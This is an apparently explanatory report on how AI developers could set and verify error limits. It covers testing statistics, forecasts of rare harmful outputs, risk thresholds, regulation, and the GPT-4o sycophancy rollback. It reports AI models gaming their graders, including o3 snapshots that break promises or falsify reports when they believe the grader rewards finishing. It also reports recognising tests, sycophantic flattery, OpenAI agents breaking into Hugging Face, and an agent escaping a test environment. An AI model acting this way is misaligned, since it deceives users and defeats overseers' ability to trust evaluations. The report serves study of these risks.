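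A service of this size answers 3 million test requests in under five minutes, but having two doctors grade every answer, as in the specimen tolerance, would take about 250 person-years of work. The company could have a program screen the answers first. If the program flagged one answer in 1,000, the doctors would have only 3,000 to read, which would take about 500 hours of work. But they would not see any dangerous answers that the program missed, and the program may have the same weaknesses as the reward model.

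### Targets that testing can't reach

Two papers from 1993 explain why engineers can't demonstrate the strictest software targets by testing. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a flight computer whose probability of failing during a ten-hour flight must be at most one in a billion. Its average time to failure would have to be about 10 billion hours, so someone testing one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies the wait would still be 114 years, and budgets rarely allowed more than ten copies.

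Finding and fixing bugs doesn't shorten testing enough, because the bugs that remain tend to cause failures less often than those already fixed. In an earlier experiment whose data Butler and Finelli used, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the twenty-third would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs a second. Engineers also can't multiply the failure rates of several less reliable programs to show that together they meet the target, because no feasible experiment could confirm that the programs fail independently at such low rates.

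Butler and Finelli allow one exception. Engineers could show that a system meets the same target with about 1.3 years of testing if the system receives only one input a day in use and each input takes a tenth of a second to test. A chatbot is closer to this case than a flight computer, because a company can run thousands of copies at once. But Butler and Finelli warn that checking whether an answer is right often takes much longer than producing it, which is the problem the company has with its doctors.

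The other paper, *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* by Littlewood and Strigini (1993), grew out of requirements for failure probabilities below one in a billion, as they recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). They argued that such requirements are often near or beyond the limit of what engineers can achieve, and even more often beyond what engineers can demonstrate. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the reliability levels that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest".

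A short calculation makes the difficulty plain. Suppose someone starts with no idea of the failure rate and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After $n$ clean tests, the probability that the next $n$ will also be clean is

$$\frac{\int_0^1 (1-p)^{2n}\,dp}{\int_0^1 (1-p)^{n}\,dp} = \frac{n+1}{2n+1} \approx \frac{1}{2}$$

After 3 million clean tests, this person should give only even odds that the chatbot will get through its first five minutes of full use without a dangerous answer. Someone who already had good reason to expect a very low rate of dangerous answers could be more confident, but that reason would have to come from something other than the tests.

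In aviation, assurance that software meets a limit comes mainly from how engineers design and build it. The aviation software standard DO-178C, quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, gives no guidance on methods that predict reliability from measures of the development process, because none gave results "in which confidence can be placed". Instead, it relies on a development process that is stricter for software whose failure would be more dangerous. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, but notes that extremely high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

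Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, want engineers to choose designs that they can analyse mathematically, with few interacting components and simple patterns of failure. A language model has billions of interacting parameters that nobody chose by hand. The company therefore can't substitute mathematical analysis for testing, as aviation does, and would have no evidence that a model on its own meets a limit of one in a billion. Testing can support a limit of one in 10,000, however, if the tests resemble use.

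### Forecasting failures too rare to see

An ordinary test records only whether an answer was acceptable, not how likely an unacceptable one was. Suppose the chatbot refuses a request for instructions to make a poison gas 9,999 times out of 10,000. One test of that prompt will almost certainly count as a pass. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, instead estimate the prompt's *elicitation probability*, the chance that it draws out the unwanted behaviour, which here is 1 in 10,000. They estimate it by sampling many answers to the same prompt or, with less computation, by calculating the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful answer.

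Much of the risk in a large deployment comes from the few prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities. Write $Q(n)$ for the elicitation probability that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds. Statistical theory about extreme values suggests, and their experiments roughly confirm, that for large $n$

$$-\ln Q(n) \approx c\,n^{-k}$$

Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts therefore multiplies $-\ln Q$ by the same factor. Jones and colleagues estimate $c$ and $k$ from the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test set, then extend the fitted line to larger numbers of prompts.

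Suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.0001, and one in 1,000 has one above 0.001. If $Q$ is the threshold, $-\ln Q$ falls from 9.2 to 6.9, a factor of 0.75. Applying the same factor for each of two more tenfold increases in the number of prompts brings it to 3.9. The company can therefore forecast, without having seen any harmful answers, that the worst of 100,000 prompts will produce one about 2% of the time.

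To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000. The average error, measured on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

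They also forecast the chance of getting at least one harmful answer when every prompt is tried once. This can be high even if no prompt is especially dangerous. If 100,000 prompts each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance that at least one does is 63%. Forecasts of this total risk based on 1,000 prompts were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

In a second set of experiments, which involved no attackers, Jones and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet up to 100,000 sets of standing instructions, such as those for a sales or medical assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. They forecast the highest probability of a misaligned choice to within 5 percentage points on average. The error rose to 14 points in the cases that matter most, where no instructions in the test set had made the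 misaligned choice the more likely one. Answers to multiple-choice questions may also be a poor guide to what a model does in real work.

An error factor of 20 or 50 is far too large to certify that a chatbot meets a limit of one in a million. The forecasts are more useful as a warning. A company whose forecast exceeds its limit has good reason to delay release, even if no test produced a failure. A forecast well below the limit is weaker evidence that the limit is met, since about a third of the forecasts in the main experiment were too low. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, but forecasting from 1,000 prompts to a billion requests would span six. They also suggest using the method after release to estimate how much longer a service can run before a serious failure becomes likely.

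### When tests do not resemble use

The forecasts and the rule of three both assume that test prompts come from the same distribution as real requests. Jones and colleagues didn't study cases where the distributions differ. They hope that past use will often be representative of future use, but note that attackers adapt to a model's defences and that people find new uses for more capable models.

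Even a few unfamiliar requests can greatly limit what testing shows. If one real request in 1,000 is of a kind that the tests never sampled, the system could fail on all of them, so 3 million tests without a failure show only that the overall failure rate is below about one in 1,000. More tests of the same kind will not lower that bound.

The tests also have to be independent. A company that writes 100 medical questions and has a model rephrase each one 100 times has 10,000 prompts. If the chatbot handles every version of a question the same way, the company has effectively run 100 tests, and the rule of three supports a limit of 3 in 100 rather than 3 in 10,000.

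The company can reduce both problems by drawing its prompts at random from recent use, as the specimen tolerance required. Random sampling doesn't help if the chatbot responds differently to prompts it identifies, correctly or not, as tests.

### Models that respond to the grader

*Reward-seeking* is the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader may be a reward model in training, a scorer in a test or a monitor in use. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes this from reward hacking. A program that steers a boat in circles because circling scores points is reward hacking but not reward-seeking, since it has no concept of a grader. A model that could rig its software tests, but refrains because it expects the grader to catch the cheating, is reward-seeking without reward hacking. It behaves exactly as its developers want,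 so it will pass a test of behaviour.

Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, found a way to detect whether a model is seeking reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), they changed what models believed about their graders and checked whether the models' behaviour changed too. They couldn't do this by telling a model in the prompt what its grader wanted, because some models recognised such a prompt as a test and chose the answer they thought the testers would approve of.

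Researchers trained the models on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, that described a grader's preferences as fact. One copy of a model was trained on documents in which the grader prefers single quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership prefers double ones. A second copy was trained on the reverse. If each copy writes code in the style that its documents attribute to the grader, the model is following the grader's preferences over the leadership's.

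In early experiments, the documents described only one authority, and models inferred that other people shared its preference. A model that adopted the grader's style might therefore have been trying to please users rather than the grader. Adding a second authority with a conflicting preference removed this ambiguity.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right authority in nearly every comparison. The exception was the version trained to please users, which still favoured the grader slightly in three of the four sets of tasks, perhaps because the original model already did.

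They then applied the method to four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run with no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later snapshots sided with the grader more strongly against users, OpenAI's leadership and European Union law, though the increase was clear in some sets and weak or uncertain in others. The results changed comparatively little when the documents set any two of those three authorities against each other, so later snapshots had not just become better at absorbing documents.

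In the most striking experiment, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, and then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other had learned the opposite. This is how often each copy broke its promise:

| Snapshot of o3 | Believed the grader rewards finishing | Believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
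|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late snapshot looks more honest than the early one if both believe the grader rewards honesty, but far less honest if they believe the opposite. A company that tested only under the first belief would conclude that training had improved the model. The difference also grew in a second task, where the model was under pressure to falsify a regulatory report.

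A pass may therefore show only that the model knew what the grader rewarded. The rule of three can't correct for this. If a model gives 3 million safe answers while it believes that graders punish dangerous ones, the company has learned the model's failure rate only under that belief. Finding faults and training them away may not help either, because the model may learn what graders check in that kind of situation without learning to avoid the fault in general.

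Reading the model's reasoning only partly solves this problem. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's findings on Claude Opus 4.8. Monitoring of the model's internal activity showed signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. These signs appeared even when neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading.

The damage from reward-seeking depends on what the model believes when it is in use. A chatbot that always suspects a grader is present, and expects it to reward safe answers, might behave as well with patients as it did in the tests. Meinke expects reward-seeking models to misbehave once they predict that graders are absent, imperfect or open to manipulation. He gives the example of OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He argues that training had surely never rewarded that act, and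 that the agents arrived at it by pursuing a high score.

The o3 results come from one training run, mostly on short programming tasks, and the snapshots had not been through the safety training that a finished product receives. Højmark and colleagues also had to assume that the invented documents changed only the beliefs they were meant to change. But they found the same pattern in two other models, which Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tests. When the models chose between two ways of writing lists in code, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

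### The attempt on Olmo 3

On 4 December 2026 vigji (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong, published *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, an attempt to replicate the study. RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the kind of training that uses verifiers. Olmo 3 suits the question well because its developers have published versions from before and after this stage. The effect did not appear, a result vigji calls bad for the research and good for Olmo's alignment.

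Perhaps Olmo isn't a reward-seeker. OpenAI may have applied far more reinforcement learning to o3, or used tasks in which thinking about the grader helped more often. In that case reward-seeking would depend on how a company trains its model, and some companies could trust their test results more than others could. The small effect in Kimi K2.5 also suggests that models differ a lot.

But the method may have failed on Olmo. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the measurements became reliable. They warned that a null result on a new model could mean either that the model doesn't seek reward or that the set-up was poor. A model can also repeat an invented fact correctly when asked but fail to use it in a task, which would hide any reward-seeking.

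A control experiment could help separate these explanations. Researchers would train one copy of Olmo to please its grader, as Højmark and colleagues did with gpt-oss-120b, and apply the same documents to it. If the method detected the habit in that copy but not in the ordinary version, the null result would be evidence that Olmo's training had not made it a reward-seeker. If the method missed the habit in that copy too, the null result would not be informative about Olmo. A company using such a measurement to decide on a release would need to run the same control on its own model.

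## Who should set the limit

Suppose a company tests its medical chatbot thoroughly and learns that one answer in 20,000 is dangerous. More testing could make that figure more precise, but no test can show whether it is low enough. At a million answers a day, the chatbot gives 50 dangerous ones. It may also persuade 200 people a day to see a doctor about an illness they would have ignored. Whether the benefit to those 200 makes up for the danger to the people who get the 50 bad answers is not a technical question, partly because they are different people, and the company earns money from both groups.

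The Health and Safety Executive's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988) uses the example of a dam to illustrate the problem. The people who live near it bear the risk, while many of those who benefit live further away. An engineer can estimate how likely the dam is to fail, but that skill gives the engineer no special authority to decide how much danger the neighbours should bear for other people's benefit.

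### How Britain came to publish its nuclear limits

British regulators used to leave discussion of industrial risks largely to experts. Many experts thought the numbers were too uncertain and difficult for the public, and some said openly that most people only wanted to believe there was no risk. Sir Frank Layfield disagreed. He ran the public inquiry into Sizewell B, a nuclear reactor planned for the Suffolk coast, and in his 1986 report he wrote that "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk". He recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which then regulated nuclear safety, publish guidelines on tolerable risk so that the public, experts and Parliament could respond to them.

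HSE published its document on 4 February 1988, according to Hansard (1988), the official record of Parliament. HSE then invited comments and published them. Michael Barnes, who ran the next inquiry (into a proposed station at Hinkley Point), examined the document closely, and HSE issued a revised version in 1992.

HSE explained that it set the limit for workers at a risk of death of about 1 in 1,000 a year because that was the highest risk that any large group of British workers ordinarily accepted. It then decided that the limit for the public should be at least ten times stricter, and noted that the result was about the same as the risk of dying in a traffic accident. HSE based the limit for workers on evidence about what people put up with, but the factor of ten was a judgement.

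Because HSE had published its reasoning, Barnes could challenge it. He wanted a limit for the public ten times stricter than HSE's. HSE kept its general limit but adopted his figure as the benchmark for new nuclear stations. He also proposed a limit on the average risk to a plant's workers. HSE refused to make this a standard because an operator could lower the average by counting more office staff, without making anyone safer.

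HSE called its limits "tolerable" rather than "acceptable". By its definition, people who tolerate a risk live with it for the sake of some benefit, trust that someone is controlling it properly, and expect further reductions where possible. People who accept a risk are prepared to take it more or less as it is.

The law also separated general policy from individual decisions. HSE answered to a commission whose members represented employers, employees, local authorities and the public, but the commission could not tell HSE whether to license a particular plant.

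### Committees and aviation regulators

Committees of specialists wrote the European building codes, which recommend safety factors but let each country set its own. Engineers in different countries can therefore calculate a beam's strength the same way, while each government remains responsible for deciding how safe its buildings must be. Similarly, the US Food and Drug Administration asked for more accurate glucose meters than the international standard required.

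*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that in American aviation the FAA, rather than each company, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. The officials who first worked out that frequency did not ask passengers. This caused little controversy, perhaps because passengers bear most of the risk and get most of the benefit, and a crash is also a disaster for the airline and the manufacturer.

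People who ask a chatbot about their own symptoms are like airline passengers. But if criminals use the same model to attack a hospital's computers, the patients are more like the people living below the dam. They may never have used the model, and they had no say in its release. The case for involving the public is much stronger in the second situation.

### Ways to justify a number

Many regulators copy limits from elsewhere. Koessler and colleagues found that many use one in a million a year as the acceptable risk of death for an individual. Limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people vary far more, from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year. Copying a limit also doesn't explain how anyone justified the original number.

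One answer is to look at the risks people already accept. In *Social benefit versus technological risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr argued that society finds an acceptable balance between benefits and accidental deaths by trial, error and correction. He compared death rates with estimated benefits for activities such as skiing, flying and using electricity, and concluded that people accept roughly 1,000 times as much risk from voluntary activities as from involuntary ones. He also found that the accepted risk rose with about the cube of the benefit, so people would accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

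Starr's rule is hard to apply to a chatbot. Someone who asks it about a rash has chosen to use it, but a patient whose doctor consults it has not, so the same model would have two limits that differ by a factor of 1,000. A deeper problem is that people may put up with a risk because they don't know about it or can't avoid it. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein note in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception* that Starr's method assumes society has already reached an "essentially optimum" balance. When they surveyed people directly in the 1970s, respondents generally thought that existing risks were too high. HSE's limit for workers has the same weakness, because some people take dangerous jobs for lack of better ones. Society also needs time to reach a balance by trial and error, and AI models change every few months.

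Another method is to compare costs with benefits. Koessler and colleagues describe how maritime regulators used aviation, which has good statistics and an excellent safety record, to estimate how much benefit society should receive for each death. The regulators measured benefit by company revenue and applied the same ratio to ships. Revenue would be a poor measure for AI, because a scientific discovery might be worth far more than the company earned from it. Total benefits can also outweigh total harms when one group gets the benefits and another is harmed.

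A third possibility is to trust professionals. *Approaches to Acceptable Risk* (Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues, 1980) found this method and the other two each inadequate on their own. Professionals know what is feasible, but they are not trained to judge how much a life is worth. Their habits may also reflect what their clients were willing to pay for. Formal analysis contains similar judgements, which outsiders may find harder to see.

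Fischhoff and colleagues argue that people accept options rather than risks. A chatbot that gives one dangerous answer in 10,000 may be a good choice for someone who can't see a doctor, but not if a safer chatbot is available at the same price. A limit that seemed reasonable when the company set it can therefore become too loose when a safer alternative appears, even if the chatbot hasn't changed.

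HSE proposed settling the matter by public discussion, through elected institutions and the courts, as a country settles other questions about who gains and who loses. But *Risk within reason* warns that people who bear a risk but don't share the cost of reducing it are likely to demand too much safety. The public might insist on a limit so strict that the company withdraws the chatbot, leaving people who have no doctor with nothing. A public body that asks for opinions should therefore also explain the drawbacks of a stricter limit, including who would lose the service.

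### What a threshold should decide

Companies that develop advanced AI usually base their limits on *capability thresholds*, which are levels of ability at which a model needs extra safeguards, rather than on how much harm the model is likely to cause. Koessler and colleagues want companies to set limits on likely harm (*risk thresholds*) first and use them to work out where the capability thresholds should be.

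Suppose a government decides that a model may raise the yearly chance of a biological attack by at most 1 in 10,000. If 100 people a year would try to use the model to carry out an attack, it may raise each person's chance of success by at most 1 in 1 million. Evaluators would then look for the level of biological skill at which the model would exceed that limit, and make that level the capability threshold. If 1,000 people would try, the limit per person falls to 1 in 10 million.

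Nobody knows either number well. Companies know what their models can do, while governments have intelligence about who might misuse them. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that risk thresholds inform decisions, not determine them. For example, an estimate above the threshold could require the company to tell its board or a regulator, or to commission more tests, without automatically blocking the release. They would give the thresholds more weight as estimates improve.

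A strict rule that forbids release above a certain error rate is reasonable for a medical chatbot, provided the tests resemble actual use, because dangerous answers are common enough to count and doctors can recognise them. For a biological attack or a loss of control, a strict rule would rely too heavily on a guess about the risk.

### Marginal risk

Many AI companies judge a model by its *marginal risk*, the difference between the risk with the model and the risk in some baseline situation. This makes sense up to a point, because a model that repeats what any library contains adds little danger. But a model's marginal risk depends on the baseline chosen. Ziosi and colleagues found companies using human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model and competitors' models as baselines.

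A moving baseline allows the total risk to grow unnoticed. Suppose each company may release a chatbot that gives up to 10% more dangerous answers than the best one on the market, and each new release uses the whole allowance and replaces the last. After eight releases the rate has risen by a factor of

$$1.1^8 \approx 2.14$$

The rate more than doubled even though every company kept to its limit. Koessler and colleagues add that if companies also count the models they expect from rivals, each could behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

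A fixed baseline prevents this drift. For medical questions, the obvious baseline is what users would do without any chatbot. This becomes harder to estimate over time, because nurse phone lines may close if most people stop calling them. Koessler and colleagues also want companies to state the increase in absolute terms. A 5% rise in fatal heart attacks would mean far more deaths than a 5% rise in fatal shark attacks.

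### What the law leaves to developers

European and Californian law requires AI developers to have limits of some kind, but mostly leaves the numbers to them.

| Law or code | What it requires | What the developer decides |
|---|---|---|
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, for the most capable general-purpose models | Define and justify criteria for accepting systemic risks, normally with measurable tiers; include a safety margin; go ahead only if the risks are acceptable | Where the tiers lie, how much risk is acceptable, and how large the margin is |
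| Article 15 of the EU AI Act, for high-risk AI systems | Achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and state that level and how it was measured in the instructions | Which measure to use and what level is appropriate, unless a standard specifies them |
| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, for large developers of the most capable models | Publish and follow a framework that explains how the developer sets thresholds for catastrophic risk | The thresholds, and how likely a catastrophe may be |

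The Code of Practice is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Its safety margin has to allow for gaps in testing, improvements to a model after its assessment, and safeguards that people get around. The Code does not set the size of the margin. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet both the Code and the Californian act, leaves the decision on whether a model has reached a threshold to "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

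Article 15 of the AI Act comes closest to setting a tolerance for error, but it gives no number. A developer covered by it could report ranking accuracy, the rate of dangerous answers or something else. The article applies only to uses that the Act classes as high-risk, such as deciding which emergency patients to treat first, so a general chatbot that answers medical questions may fall outside it. Another article requires the remaining risk to be "judged to be acceptable", also without giving a number.

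California's act defines a catastrophe as a single incident in which a model contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. It does not set an acceptable probability for such an incident, so two developers could accept very different risks of the same catastrophe and both comply. If a chatbot's advice killed 1,000 users in separate incidents, those deaths would not meet the definition.

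This flexibility is defensible while measurement methods are changing so fast, because a number fixed by law in 2024 might have applied to a test that every model now passes. But an outsider can't dispute a "holistic judgment" as easily as Barnes could dispute the figure of 1 in 10,000.

### Developers, industry bodies and regulators

Developers know their models best and can act on a limit immediately, but they also profit from a release while other people bear most of the harm. A threshold fixed in advance is harder to move, but Koessler and colleagues warn that it also gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate of the risk. Regulators could check the estimates or make companies divide them among several assessors. One assessor might estimate how much a model helps someone obtain a pathogen and another how much it helps them release the pathogen, so that no single assessor controls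 the result.

A cautious developer may lose customers to a careless one. No company can solve this problem alone, but an agreement among companies could. In *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a company would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before its models passed each threshold. Altman and Brockman argued from OpenAI's own experience. The company paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a closed test environment, and the pause had "a real competitive cost", as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

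OpenAI wants to measure progress by perplexity, a measure of ability that shows how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. A company could train two models of equal perplexity with very different reward models, and one might be much more dangerous than the other. The proposed limits could give people more time to find errors in a learned objective, but they would not limit those errors.

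The proposal also omits most of what would make it enforceable. Constantin notes that it does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In *People must remain in control of the future*, the education writer Stephen Downes (2026) called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh, since OpenAI ties the first threshold to whether people can still monitor what models do. OpenAI also concedes that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, and an association of AI companies should not make that decision.

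Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to define risk thresholds. A regulator answers to an elected government and can apply one limit to every company, so no company is put at a disadvantage by being cautious. However, the regulator needs enough expertise to check the companies' estimates and perhaps to make its own.

National regulators also face a difficulty that HSE did not have with Sizewell, because companies offer the same model all over the world. A country with few doctors could reasonably accept a higher error rate in medical answers than one with many. But different national limits make much less sense for a model that could help someone start a pandemic, since the harm would spread beyond the country that chose the looser limit.

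### Insurers and auditors

Insurers have money at stake, so they have a reason to estimate risks honestly. But they care only about harm that leads to a claim. If a user dies from a wrong dose and nobody connects the death to the chatbot that recommended it, the insurer pays nothing. Policies also cap payouts. An insurer with a $500 million cap loses no more from a $5 billion disaster than from a $500 million one, so its prices will not reflect the worst outcomes. Insurance is better suited to frequent, traceable errors than to catastrophes.

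Auditors can check whether a company meets a limit, but somebody else has to set it. Auditors also need to be independent of the company. Ziosi and colleagues report that in many early audits of AI systems, the developer chose and paid the auditor, decided what the auditor would examine, and could sometimes block publication of bad results. Suggested remedies include paying auditors from a common fund, letting a regulator assign them in rotation, and giving them a legal right to publish critical findings. Auditors also need access to more than a model's outputs, which developers may resist for security reasons.

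American companies are about to try outside auditing on a larger scale. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. They agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Reuters (2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reports that minimum standards for internal controls, a company's procedures for checking its own work, are due by 31 January 2027. If the standards cover only procedures, such as who must approve a release, an auditor could confirm that the right people approved a model without asking whether they accepted too much risk.

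HSE's approach suggests a better division of labour. Developers would measure the error and publish their method. A public body would propose a limit, explain its reasoning, invite objections from the people at risk and then decide. Auditors whom the developer didn't choose would check the results. AI companies may release several models before one consultation ends, so the limit should apply to a harm, such as dangerous medical answers, rather than to a particular model.

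### Whose judgement counts as correct

This division of labour assumes that developers can measure error before anyone makes a value judgement. They can only partly do this for a preference model, because its errors are disagreements with human raters, and choosing the raters involves a value judgement. Manufacturers of glucose meters, by contrast, can measure error against a laboratory reference that does not depend on whom they ask.

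Jha's expert and crowd raters, for example, disagreed on 9.2% of pairs. Suppose a preference model disagrees with the crowd on 5% of the same pairs. Its error rate by the experts' judgement could be anywhere from 4.2%, if the experts agree with the model on all of that 5%, to 14.2%, if they agree with it on none. Under a limit of 10%, the model would pass by the crowd's judgement but could fail by the experts'.

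The mix of raters matters as well. Suppose some patients want a blunt prognosis and others a gentle one, the two groups disagree on 10% of pairs, and the model's choices always match those of the patients who prefer bluntness. If those patients make up 80% of the raters, the average error is 2%, and if they make up half, it is 5%. The same model could pass or fail a 3% limit depending on whom the company recruited. HSE rejected Barnes's average for workers for much the same reason.

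A separate limit for each group would expose the problem but might be impossible to meet. The model must disagree with one group on every disputed pair, so the two groups' error rates add up to at least 10%, and at least one of them is 5% or higher. A single preference model that ignores who is asking therefore can't keep both groups below 3%, however much data the company collects. The company would have to let the chatbot adapt to each user, or somebody would have to decide which group should put up with more errors.

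At present the developer usually sets the limit. Ziosi and colleagues explain that developers write the specifications that guide raters. They add that critics worry about companies' profit motives and how little their staff resemble the world's population. Some researchers have designed training methods that balance competing views. Others dismiss this as "pluralism washing", because the company still decides whose views to include and how to weigh them.

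Doctors should judge whether a dose is dangerous, even if most patients prefer an answer that recommends it. Patients have a better claim to judge how bluntly a chatbot should deliver bad news. Many answers involve both kinds of question, so a rater's preference for one answer over another can mix medical fact with taste. The company would need separate ratings of accuracy and tone to tell them apart.

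A regulator that sets a maximum error rate but lets the company choose the raters leaves much of the decision to the company. It should at least require the company to disclose who the raters were, what instructions they received and how the error rate differed between groups. People affected by the chatbot could then object to the choice of raters as well as to the maximum error rate.

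## What AI companies do today

No AI company appears to have published a maximum error for the reward models it trains on. Companies do publish many measurements of how their models behave, and OpenAI has stopped some of its work because a model might have crossed a line that the company drew in advance. But a practice has to pass four tests to count as a tolerance for a learned objective:

1. There is a number.
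2. The number applies to the learned objective, and not only to the trained system's behaviour.
3. The company fixed the number before it saw the results.
4. A result outside the limit stops the release.

A company could have such a limit and keep it private. The limit would still constrain its staff, but outsiders could not challenge it.

### The GPT-4o release of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that turned out to be sycophantic. The model flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). By Sunday 27 April staff could see that something was wrong, and that night they changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

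OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, and their weights affect the result. This update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, which is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The update also included fresher data and changes to how the model uses memory. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes OpenAI's first account, in which the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

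In a hypothetical example of how this can happen, a user asks whether to leave a job to sell a product that nobody seems to want, and the model drafts a candid answer and a flattering one. The last two columns combine the two signals, with different weights on the thumbs signal.

| Answer | Primary reward | Thumbs signal | Total with 30% weight on thumbs | Total with 45% weight on thumbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
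| Candid | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Flattering | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.68 |

The flattering answer scores higher once the thumbs signal has more than 37.5% of the weight. Neither signal has become less accurate, so separate limits on each signal's ranking accuracy would not reveal the problem. The company would need a limit on the combined score, and would have to check it again whenever anyone changed the weights.

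Before the launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, were generally positive. So was the A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. But OpenAI's A/B tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among their measures, and the update had added the same kind of rating to the reward. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would tend to do well on such a test. This is why the procedure for finding a tolerance by experiment needs a judge that played no part in training.

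OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. It also tested for deception and invented facts, but more to follow overall progress than to stop a release. None of its pre-launch tests tracked sycophancy.

Some of the expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were more worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the favourable results and launched the update, a decision it later called wrong. The newsletter Interconnects estimates that OpenAI had on the order of hundreds of signals to check before a release, and says it is understandable that staff find it risky to rely on a feeling when the other scores look fine.

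Afterwards OpenAI promised to treat deception, invented facts, unreliability and personality problems as possible grounds for blocking a launch. It would do so even when the only evidence was a rough measurement or a tester's impression, and even if users in an A/B test liked the model. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process, but it didn't publish how much sycophancy would block a launch.

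A written limit could have helped, even though OpenAI had no test for sycophancy. Its staff had discussed the risk for some time, and the Model Spec already discouraged the behaviour, so writing a limit for each clause of the Spec would have required a sycophancy test before April. Choosing the limit for sycophancy would have been harder, because a little extra warmth is harmless in most conversations and dangerous in a few.

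### The pause of August 2026

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a similar case from July 2026. Staff using a model internally that was trained to work on long tasks saw failures that the existing tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access. It turned the failures into new tests and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before it restored limited access.

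Two more serious events followed within weeks. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that an unreleased model called Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the framework committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level, and that the company had never before paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face attack.

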